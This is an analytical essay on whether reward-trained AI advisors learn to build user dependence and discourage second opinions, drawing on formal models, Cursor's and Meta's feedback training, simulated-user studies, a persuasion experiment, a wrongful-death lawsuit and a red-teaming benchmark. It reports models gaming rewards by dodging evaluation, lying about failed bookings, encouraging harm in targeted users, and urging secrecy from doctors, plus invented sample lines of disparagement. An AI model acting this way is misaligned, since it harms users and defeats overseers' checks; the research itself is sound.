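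The advisor also does best to finish all its cultivating at the start. Suppose it planned to answer in this round and cultivate in the next. If it swaps the two, it takes the 0.1 loss one round earlier, which lowers its discounted total by 0.005 at γ = 0.95, but it also gains the added reliance one round earlier, which raises the total by up to 0.0095. The swap is a net gain as long as reliance is below ε̂, and Oberman uses repeated swaps of this kind to prove that the best plan is one unbroken run of cultivation followed by answers.

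The formulas give the following results for other levels of patience, with the other numbers unchanged:

| γ | Average length of the relationship (rounds) | Rounds of cultivation | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 14 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 459 | 99% |

The same advisor with the same reward would therefore let users make their own decisions in short relationships but take over almost all of those decisions in long ones. Features that lengthen a relationship, such as a memory of past conversations, can cause this behavior even if the developer doesn't change how individual answers are scored.

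The advisor's gain is modest. If q is 1, it earns a discounted total of 20 by answering in every round and about 21.2, or 6% more, by following the plan with 64 rounds of cultivation. The user can lose far more. In Oberman's example, she chooses each round between a hard task she values and an easy one she doesn't. Left alone, she always picks the hard one. The advisor points her to the easy one with both of its messages, so at 47% reliance she does the hard task in only 53% of rounds.

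An advisor that always recommended the hard task would do her no harm as long as it kept doing so. But she would still follow it in 47% of her decisions, so she could count on only the other 53% if its advice changed. A reviewer who compared each recommendation with what she would have done anyway would see no difference, because a message can build reliance while recommending her own choice.

### If checking is what makes reliance fade

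Oberman treats δ as given. One extension, not in the paper, is to suppose that reliance fades because users hear outside opinions and check the advice. A user who regularly talks to her pharmacist then has a higher δ than one who never does.

Suppose her checks make 5% of her reliance fade each round. With δ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the threshold rises to 0.1/0.105, or about 0.952. An advisor with a γ of 0.95 is just below that, so it never cultivates. If she stops checking, δ drops to zero, the threshold drops to 0.909, and the same advisor cultivates for 64 rounds. Both cases use only results that Oberman proves.

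The advisor's discounted total reward, starting from zero reliance, shows how the two strategies depend on each other:

| | Checks continue (δ = 0.05) | Checks stop (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Cultivates for 64 rounds, then answers | 19.8 | 21.2 |

Here, the advisor gains nothing by only stopping the user's checks, because the user has no reliance to preserve. It loses 0.2 by only building dependence, because reliance fades before the advisor can recover what it gave up to build it. It gains 1.2 by doing both. Economists call the two tactics complements, because each is worth more to the advisor when it also uses the other.

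When a user already relies on the advisor, discouraging checks is worthwhile for the advisor from the start. With these numbers, each percentage point of existing reliance adds about 0.10 to later reward if checks continue and 0.20 if they stop. At 20% reliance, stopping the checks would add about 1.9 to later reward, on top of the immediate gain from the pharmacist not correcting today's advice.

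At γ = 0.95, cultivating dependence becomes worthwhile for the advisor once δ falls below about 0.047, which is only slightly less than its value in the example. If δ is proportional to how often she checks, an advisor that prevents slightly more than one check in twenty has a reason to begin, though it would cultivate very little at that point. If it halves her checking, further cultivation stops being worthwhile somewhere below 22% reliance, compared with 47% when she never checks.

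Moderate checking can also change the timing of cultivation. When reliance fades, an advisor that stops cultivating loses the reliance it has built, so cultivating only at the start is no longer the best plan. Oberman has no general proof for this case but computed the best policy for four sets of parameters. In one of them (η = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9), the advisor never stops cultivating and reliance settles at two thirds. In others, it cultivates whenever reliance drops below some level and stops in between. If cultivation remains worthwhile for the advisor despite a user's checking, she may therefore receive cultivating messages for as long as she uses it.

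All of this assumes that checking lowers reliance. Lu and colleagues provide some support. In their first film-review experiment, with 428 participants, reliance on the AI fell furthest when the person giving the second opinion usually disagreed with it. Even when the other person agreed with the AI's wrong answer, participants were less likely to follow it than people who saw no second opinion. The fitted model estimates that a typical participant would follow the wrong answer 64% to 71% of the time in such cases, against 79% without a second opinion. That part of the analysis was exploratory, and each participant judged only 20 reviews in one sitting. The experiment did not measure whether reliance stays lower once the second opinions stop, which is what a higher δ would mean.

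Over a longer period, checking could instead increase reliance on the assistant. In the earlier example, the assistant and the pharmacist agree in 74 decisions out of 100. A user who calls the pharmacist every week would mostly hear that the assistant was right, and might come to trust it more. A reliable advisor would then build reliance by encouraging checks, and discouraging them would mainly benefit advisors whose advice doesn't stand up to checking.

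### Which rewards pay for reliance

Under a compliance reward, α follows from the reward itself rather than from an assumption about users. If the advisor earns one point whenever the user follows its recommendation, its average reward per round is ε, so α equals 1. Taken literally, the model also implies that such an advisor loses no reward in the current round by cultivating, because whether the user follows the advice depends on the reliance already built up, not on how helpful the message is. With c at zero, the threshold is zero, and an advisor that gives any weight to later rounds always cultivates. In practice, a weaker answer would probably persuade fewer people immediately. If cultivating lowered compliance in the current round by ten percentage points, c would again be 0.1.

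An outcome reward can also encourage an advisor to build reliance, but only when following the advisor is better for the user than what she would otherwise do. If her unaided decisions turn out well 70% of the time and the advisor's recommendations 90% of the time, the advisor gains an average of 0.2 in reward for each decision she switches to basing on its advice. But if she would otherwise call the pharmacist and settle every disagreement correctly, she would be right 98% of the time, so getting her to skip the call would lower the advisor's reward by an average of 0.08 per decision.

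An approval reward encourages a model to build dependence only if reliant users give higher ratings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they may not. In a randomized trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through warmth, humor and claims of lived experience, and others avoided one.

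On a 100-point scale, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. They rated these versions no more helpful than other users rated theirs, and this did not change over the month. They found them more engaging, but this gap shrank from 11 points to 4. The researchers also assigned topics at random, and the contrast between topics was sharper. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, but rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful.

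On these figures, α could be zero or negative for an advisor rewarded for helpfulness ratings. The trial does not test this directly, because the model's manner and the topic could affect ratings independently of reliance. A different measure of approval would also give a different answer, since relationship-seeking versions raised participants' intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. A developer who rewards return visits instead of ratings may therefore supply the αε term that the ratings lack.

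The cost c is also uncertain and may even be negative. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 1,604 people considered a conflict with someone else, either imagined or from their own lives, and got a reply from an AI. When the AI took their side, they rated its reply 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 6% to 8% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, in which participants again rated the flattering replies higher.

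If flattery builds reliance and earns better ratings at the same time, an advisor can build dependence without accepting lower ratings now for a later gain. It is unclear how strongly these results support that possibility. In the live conversations, the comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so part of the difference may be due to dislike of criticism. Also, people who say they would use an AI again won't necessarily follow its advice.

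According to Kirk and colleagues, chatbot developers typically train on preferences that users express after a single interaction. Such training ignores later rounds, so it can instill habits that please users immediately and also build reliance (free cultivation), but it doesn't favor messages that lower the current rating for the sake of later ones (costly cultivation). Developers of recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping or video sites, already train for the longer term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) is one example, and it cites a 2020 system for maximizing cumulative engagement and several later ones for retaining users. A chatbot developer who adopted these methods would be raising γ.

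### Where the model simplifies

Oberman's theorem identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but training may never find it. For someone who asks for advice once a week, 64 rounds take more than a year, and the training procedure would have to connect a slightly worse answer with a better rating months later. The 6% difference in total reward could easily be too small to detect among other influences on ratings. The exact schedule of 64 rounds and then a stop is therefore not a prediction about real chatbots. The result for impatient advisors is more robust. Below the threshold, cultivation that sacrifices immediate reward earns less overall than answering, so training that works as intended should remove it.

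Developers can also select for long-term results. A company might train each version of a chatbot on single conversations but keep the version whose users are still active after three months. Behavior that builds dependence could then persist even if it lowered immediate ratings and training never took later conversations into account.

The user in the model either does what the message recommends or does what she would have done anyway. Real users also reason from what they read. The assistant might tell the woman to inject because stomach pain is common in the first weeks, and she might realize that hers began after six months and decide to wait. In a supplement to the paper, Oberman shows that such a user can always do at least as well as one who ignores the content of the messages. The two do equally well at zero reliance, when messages have no effect, and at full reliance, when her own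 conclusions don't affect her decisions. It is not known whether she does steadily worse as reliance increases between those points. The advisor has the same incentive to cultivate reliance in both kinds of user, unless her reasoning also makes her reliance fade faster.

The more consequential assumption is that only cultivation raises ε in the recursion, so the quality of the advice has no effect on reliance. Oberman adopts this as a worst case, and it conflicts with what researchers observe. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites studies in which a model's accuracy and the user's past experience with it strongly affected reliance, and one that links changes in trust to both users' prior expectations and the results.

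*When not to help* (2025) models a user whose reliance on an AI depends on how useful its advice is. She becomes more likely to follow the AI after its advice saves her from an error, or after she ignores it and gets something wrong. She becomes less likely to follow it after it advises her on a decision she would have got right anyway. A patient advisor still tries to increase her reliance, but one way to do so is to stay silent when it has nothing to add. This does her little harm and keeps her attention for when she needs the advice.

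So the advisor still has an incentive to invest in the relationship after this change, but it no longer follows that the investment harms the user. She is protected only if she can tell both how her decision turned out and how it would have turned out without the advice. That is a demanding assumption, and someone who never checks can rarely meet it. An advisor that discourages second opinions and verification makes her reliance depend less on its accuracy, and her behavior comes to resemble Oberman's worst case.

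Oberman also assumes that the user's wants stay fixed, and measures her losses against her original goals. But wants can shift within weeks. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that after a month of daily personal conversations with an AI, participants' preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. After open-ended conversations, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. A user who comes to prefer the advisor's company will presumably seek fewer outside opinions, which lowers δ and strengthens the incentive to cultivate. Her loss also becomes harder to calculate, because if she now wants the easy task, someone has to decide whether to measure the loss against her old goals or her new ones.

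Her skill at deciding alone also stays constant in the model. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), by contrast, skill and reliance change together, and small initial differences can lead to very different outcomes. If her unaided skill declines while α, η and δ stay the same, the advisor's threshold still holds, but her loss is larger than ε alone indicates. Oberman analyzes two safeguards, limits on reliance and regular resets of the advisor's memory, but they would not restore her skill.

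### Habits and switching costs in economics

The advice model resembles Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988), in which past consumption builds up a stock that fades at a constant rate, much as reliance does, and a larger stock leads to more consumption. Oberman points out that patience has opposite effects in the two theories. Becker and Murphy's consumer plans her own consumption, and impatience makes her more likely to become addicted, whereas in the advice model the advisor does the planning, and its patience makes the user dependent.

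The closer parallel is with firms whose customers find it costly to change supplier. In the work Oberman describes, chiefly by Paul Klemperer, these firms invest by charging a low price to win customers, then harvest by charging the locked-in ones more. Oberman also cites a 2024 analysis by Triviza, in which a monopolist sells a habit-forming good below cost at first and above marginal cost later. The switching-cost models have no critical level of patience, because the incentive to invest grows smoothly as patience increases. An advisor whose patience is below γ*, however, does not cultivate dependence at all.

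A firm invests by offering a discount, so its customers gain at first and pay more later. Oberman's advisor invests by giving a worse answer, so the user is worse off from the first round. Unlike a firm, the advisor has no competitors in the model. If users could switch easily, an advisor that gave noticeably worse answers would probably lose them before it could benefit from their dependence. Flattery that users rate highly from the start would not drive them away, and competition might even spread it.

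## What models do when being followed is rewarded

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains one of its models on something very close to a reward for being followed. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key or rejects by continuing to type. Cursor trains the model on these choices, and takes about two hours to release a new version and collect the next batch.

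Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by showing it only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before. The simplest reading is that the model learned to stay silent when a rejection was likely.

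That is a harmless way to raise compliance, and Tab has few other ways to do so. It produces only code, so it can't tell a programmer that a colleague's review is unnecessary. It also tries to predict what she was about to do, so a good suggestion is one she would have typed anyway. But Jain gives no figures on whether the accepted code worked, and Tab could also have learned to write code that only looks right at a glance.

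Other developers could easily copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* demonstrates it with an open-source editor plugin that reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has more ways to influence its reward because it writes messages and runs commands as well as editing files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports training it on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

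Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative reward. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

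Both tricks raised the reward by avoiding evaluation. Discouraging a second opinion would work similarly but be harder to notice. The clarifying questions caused a visible drop in edits. If an agent got programmers to review less of its code, more edits would persist and complaints would probably fall, and Cursor treats both as signs of improvement. Nothing suggests that this happened with Composer, but those two figures alone couldn't rule it out.

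Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so users end up reporting each exploit as a bug. This depends on users noticing the problem. Programmers are unusually well placed to notice because they can easily check code with compilers and test suites, while a person asking about stomach pain has no comparable way to check the answer.

### Training on heart reactions

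Meta has trained a chatbot with a reward for user approval. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in 1,000. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

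| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Since hearts are rare, the 28% increase means only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

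Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so training on hearts rewards farewells. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In one of the paper's examples, the higher-scoring reply to an unhappy user dropped its closing question and added a list of resources for people who need support or someone to talk to, which is roughly the opposite of building dependence. One example proves little, but it shows that an approval reward can favor sending a user elsewhere. What a model learns from such a reward depends heavily on when users click.

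### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues had earlier found much worse behavior. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings of its replies from simulated users, most of them played by the same model, and built 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In therapy-style conversations, the trained model encouraged violence and drug use when users wanted that encouragement. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks. It also agreed with extreme political opinions and lied about travel bookings.

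The booking conversations come closest to discouragement. The assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and a user who then dropped the plan would not find out that the tool had failed.

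The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations hardly declined, although the models did better on standard safety tests. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four variants worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. A developer who filtered out false statements about doctors might likewise end up with an assistant that discourages appointments by asking whether they are worth the trouble.

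In another experiment, only some therapy users rewarded harmful replies. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' implied that they made their own decisions. Even when the first group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and treat everyone else properly. Its scores on tests for flattery and toxicity matched those of the untrained model. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. If a model learned to discourage second opinions only among users who rarely seek them, a test on typical users could likewise miss the behavior, because the assistant would freely recommend that those users ask a pharmacist.

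These models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers call some of the simulated feedback unrealistic. Later results from live products support part of their findings, since Meta's and Cursor's models also learned to exploit user feedback. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

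The exploits in live products were far milder, however. One likely reason is that Meta combined hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, while Cursor tests each version for regressions before release. Worse behavior may also have gone unnoticed, because the published figures are averages over all users or broad types of use, and harm to 2% of users would barely change them.

### A chatbot with a fund to promote

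*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes a University of Bayreuth experiment with real people, though its chatbot followed written instructions instead of learning from a reward. Each of the 2,300 participants set a fixed amount, between 15 and 100 units of play money, to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

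Which fund is better depends only on the amount invested. A leaves the investor with more money at 66 units or less, and B does at 67 or more, however the index moves. Anyone can check this with one multiplication per fund. For example, a purchase of 50 units leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 in A or (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in B, and the index then multiplies either amount by the same factor.

Of the participants who had no advisor, 63.7% chose the better fund. The others discussed the choice with either GPT-5 mini or a person who earned a commission if the participant picked a particular fund. The advisor was randomly assigned to promote either the better fund or the worse one.

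| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated affiliation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could profit from their choice, but this made no detectable difference. Competence also offered limited protection. Among participants who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did so when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund.

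These figures also suggest that a chatbot trained with a reward for compliance, and able to choose which fund to recommend, would on average receive more reward for recommending the better one. Participants followed the unaffiliated chatbot 87.2% of the time when it promoted the better fund and 65.6% of the time when it promoted the worse one.

Rewarding a chatbot for being followed does much less to steer it toward correct advice when people's instincts are wrong. Without advice, most participants chose B, perhaps because its percentage fee is lower. Among those for whom A was better, 74% followed the unaffiliated chatbot when it recommended A and 84% when it recommended B. With the bank's chatbot, the figures were 86% and 81%. These groups are small, and Greubel and colleagues did not test this comparison, but training a chatbot on compliance would not clearly teach it to correct the mistake.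 It could recommend B to everyone and be followed about as often as if it gave the right advice.

A reward based on user approval would slightly favor promoting the better fund. Participants rated their satisfaction with the unaffiliated chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

The study does not show whether the chatbot discouraged participants from comparing the funds. Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort the advisors' arguments into those about fees, risk, the advisor's authority and anything else, with no category for discouraging comparison or outside advice. Most conversations were also very short, often with a single message from the participant, so the chatbot had little opportunity to discourage either.

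One of the instructions came close to scripted discouragement. If a participant asked for a calculation of all possible outcomes, the chatbot had to reply that this was not possible. Six periods with two possible index movements each give 64 outcomes, and nobody needs them to compare the funds. But a participant told that the calculation is impossible might still conclude that no calculation could settle which fund was better. Since the instruction applied whichever fund the chatbot promoted, the experiment can't show how much it mattered.

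### An advisor that learns to exaggerate

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) examines what an advisor learns from reward alone when its interests differ from those of the person it advises. The study uses mathematical analysis and simulations, with no language models or human participants.

The advisor sees a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message. The person, who can't see x, then chooses an action y. Their payoffs are

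person: −(y − x)²

advisor: −(y − x − b)²

so the person wants to match x, while the advisor wants an action that is higher by b. A rental platform that suggests prices to hosts could be in this position if it preferred higher prices than the hosts did. For each value of x, the advisor keeps an estimate Q of how well each message pays, and updates it after every use:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff received

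where α sets the speed of learning. It mostly sends messages with high estimates and occasionally tries one at random. The person knows the advisor's current habits and chooses the average value of x that fits the message.

If the advisor and the person it advises want the same thing (b = 0), the advisor learns to communicate well even if its messages are meaningless at first. In the baseline case, any stable outcome delivers at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

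If their interests differ, the advisor never settles on a stable policy. Suppose b is 0.1 and x is 0.5. The advisor does better by sending the message that people take to mean 0.6. Once it does this regularly, people learn to read that message as a lower number, and the advisor has to exaggerate further. The advisor ends up sending the same message for all high values of x. For lower values, the meanings of the messages keep changing, but the messages still reveal x almost exactly. In the simulations, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory, which assumes a fully rational advisor.

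A conflict of interest therefore need not make a reward-trained advisor uninformative, as long as people know how much it currently exaggerates. Calvano and colleagues assume that people always know the advisor's current habits. Real users would have to learn them by comparing the advice with results or with other sources. An advisor that discouraged such comparisons would deprive users of the knowledge that makes its exaggeration harmless in the model. Frequent retraining could also make the habits hard to track. Cursor, for example, can replace Composer several times a day.

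The model can't show whether an advisor would learn to discourage comparisons, because the person in it has no other source to consult and no message can affect how much she knows about the advisor.

### What longer training and memory would change

A model's incentive to discourage a second opinion depends on when the reward arrives. If a user rates an answer as soon as she has read it, she hasn't yet called her pharmacist, so a sentence that would prevent the call raises the rating only if she likes it. If the reward depends on what she finally does, the same sentence can increase the reward within a single conversation. In the earlier arithmetic, reducing the share of users who call from a half to a quarter raised compliance from 96% to 98%.

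Training on single conversations still leaves out any gains the sentence produces in later conversations. If the sentence changed the user's habits for ten conversations, it would add 0.2 followed recommendations in total, but a single-conversation score would include only 0.02. In Oberman's model, such training sets the advisor's patience to zero.

Multi-turn training scores a whole series of exchanges and can credit an early message for its later effects, but it is harder to do. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly over the short conversations. They blame their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, but their experiments don't test this.

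Both companies plan to use slower signals. Meta names retention and trust as candidates, though it warns that long-term signals such as retention are harder to predict from individual replies. Cursor is preparing for tasks on which users return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these tasks to be more informative, because the programmer will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Training on slower signals isn't bad for users in itself, since a score for finished work is closer to an outcome reward, but a score for return visits rewards the advisor for being needed.

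Meta chose hearts as a signal for single-reply training partly because they correlated with retention. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. More hearts may not cause more return visits, but a developer who selects a signal for this reason is rewarding what tends to accompany them, even if each reply is scored on its own.

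The length of training determines which behavior earns reward, while memory determines what information the model has about a user when it answers. A model trained only on single conversations could use memory to distinguish users who always follow its advice from those who usually ask a pharmacist. Williams and colleagues' model used the background descriptions in a similar way. The researchers warn that a chatbot with memory could learn, from one person's feedback, harmful behavior that appears only with that person. But memory alone doesn't give a model reason to sacrifice immediate reward to cultivate a user, because only training that counts later conversations would reward it for doing so.

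### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on whether people followed its advice and then measured whether it discouraged them from consulting anyone else. Tab was rewarded when programmers accepted its suggestions, but it can't talk to them. Composer can talk to programmers, but Cursor published nothing on whether they reviewed its code less. Greubel and colleagues measured what people chose but did not train the chatbot.

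Williams and colleagues came closest to testing whether models rewarded for being followed discourage second opinions. In their conversations about harmful actions, the user's decision affected the later ratings, and the model learned to influence that decision. But the users had nobody else to ask, so the model could gain nothing by keeping them from other sources. We can only infer that a model would discourage second opinions if users could get them. The inference rests on the fact that a model rewarded for compliance scores higher when users don't find reasons elsewhere to reject its advice, and on the repeated finding that models learn whatever tricks raise their scores.

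Adding a simulated pharmacist to their setup and rewarding the model whenever the user acted on its original recommendation would make it a direct test. For comparison, a second copy of the model would need a reward based on outcomes, since some second opinions aren't worth seeking. The simulated users would also have to check often and change their minds when the pharmacist was right. A short experiment could easily miss the effect, since in the earlier arithmetic a discouraging sentence with a weak advantage took about 107 rounds of training to spread. Testing for cultivation would be harder, because the same simulated users would have to return many times and rely on the advisor more or less depending on what it had told them before.

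## How discouragement and dependence-building appear in conversations

An assistant can keep a user from calling her pharmacist by telling her that pharmacists are useless, or by answering so smoothly that she never thinks of calling. The table lists seven forms of discouragement and dependence-building, from easiest to hardest to spot. Each line is an invented reply to the woman who wonders whether to skip her next injection because of stomach pain.

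| Form | Invented line | What a reviewer would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disparaging a rival source | "Your pharmacist will only read you the leaflet." | The remark itself |
| Urging secrecy | "I wouldn't mention the pain to your doctor. She'll take you off the drug." | The request itself |
| Pressing urgency | "Inject tonight or you'll lose the progress you've made." | That one day's delay would do no harm |
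| Telling her she can't judge | "People on this drug misread their own symptoms, so go by what I tell you." | That she could have judged |
| Leaving out sources or steps | "Studies show that this kind of pain is harmless." | That the answer names no study |
| Never mentioning a check | "Take it after a light meal." | That the leaflet lists this pain as a reason to call |
| Finishing the task and teaching nothing | "Send me your symptoms each week and I'll tell you whether to inject." | That months later she still can't decide alone |

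A reviewer can't quote an omission, and she will notice a missing source or a missing suggestion to ask a pharmacist only if she knows what a better answer would have included. The harm may be visible only in averages across many conversations. Suppose 40% of users call a pharmacist after an answer that mentions one, and 25% do after an answer that doesn't. The omission then prevents 15 calls per 100 users, even though each conversation looks fine on its own.

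Doing the whole task for the user is even harder to notice, because each answer may be the best she could get. The problem appears after the assistant has told her thirty times whether to inject and she still has no rule of her own for deciding. This form mainly makes her more reliant on the assistant, while the others mainly prevent her from checking the advice she has just received.

Developers can penalize only what they or their raters notice. If a developer penalized rude remarks about pharmacists but kept a reward that rose when users didn't call one, the result would probably be more omissions. Filtering out lies in the booking experiment similarly led to a subtler tactic.

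An honest advisor could also have good reason to use almost any of these lines. For example, it should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before comparing opinions. Distinguishing the honest uses from the others requires comparing many conversations. The evidence so far consists of recorded behavior and, in a few cases, measured effects on users. None of it establishes that a compliance reward produced the behavior.

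### The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death

The most explicit examples of disparagement and secrecy come from a wrongful-death lawsuit whose claims no court has yet tested. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine to control her severe epilepsy. She died in February 2026 after cutting her dose to zero. On October 27, 2026, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the 98-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, designed a schedule that no doctor had approved and that took her from 400 milligrams a day to none in about 25 days.

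The complaint also alleges that the chatbot told Wan not to mention the reduction at an upcoming appointment with her primary care doctor, and that it praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed her falling drug level. On the parents' account, ChatGPT therefore discouraged both a second opinion, which the appointment could have given her, and independent verification, which the blood test would have provided. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* adds that the suit accuses the chatbot of presenting her doctors "as obstacles to manage".

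Some of the evidence comes from the chat logs, not only the complaint. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, and that the chatbot attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion". According to Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times account, ChatGPT advised Wan to see a doctor, then within hours praised her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription". Wan raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but in many of the conversations, including some about alarming symptoms, it did not.

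Her own symptoms were also evidence about whether the plan was working. Four days into the reduction, she felt confused while typing, and ChatGPT told her that her brain was returning to its own rhythm after the drug. When she later wrote that she was a little scared, it told her she had no need to worry. If an advisor interprets every warning sign as progress, none of the user's own observations can count against the plan, so she can find out that it is failing only by asking someone else.

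OpenAI called the case an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It says newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent help. It had not yet answered the complaint when IBTimes UK reported on the case. According to a note in *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, The Indian Express' reprint of The New York Times' report, the Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI denies those claims.

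If the quoted messages are accurate and representative, they show the behavior in one user's conversations. They are weaker evidence of its effect on Wan, because she already had reasons to avoid her doctors. Her father knew she had sometimes changed her medication before. When he pleaded with her to listen to her doctor, she answered that doctors didn't care what the side effects did to her. In May 2025 she asked ChatGPT whether she could cut up a newly prescribed antidepressant "without telling the doctor", and it replied that she absolutely could.

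In that exchange, she suggested the secrecy and the chatbot went along with it. Users and critics had faulted GPT-4o for being too agreeable, and a model trained to please people would also agree to such a request. The alleged instruction before the appointment looks less like simple agreement, though a model that had adopted her goal of a quick taper might also have given it to serve that goal. The case therefore doesn't show which reward, if any, was responsible.

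Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents' lawyers argue in the complaint that medication advice should have had the same fixed limit.

### Models under deliberate pressure

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tried to provoke dependence-building in eight models acting as mental health counselors. One of its seven categories of harm is "dependency induction", in which excessive reassurance or emotional reliance wears down the proper limits of therapy. Another is gaslighting, where the counselor comes close to telling users they can't judge for themselves by distorting or invalidating their experience.

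An AI played the client, using one of 58 psychological profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. If the counselor behaved well, a program rewrote the client's approach to exploit weak points such as past failures or low confidence, and tried again for up to five rounds. An attack counted as successful when an AI judge rated the harm at 2 or more on a scale of 1 to 5. For both dependency induction and gaslighting, the success rate was at or near 100% for most models.

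These figures describe a worst case. A counselor that failed in 40% of independent attempts would have a 92% chance of failing at least once in five. The attempts in this experiment were not independent, because each one built on what had gone wrong before. GPT-4o-mini also played the client, rewrote the attacks and judged the results, so its weaknesses could affect all three. The experiment shows that models can produce the behavior when a client pushes for it. It involved no real users and did not examine the training that made the models vulnerable.

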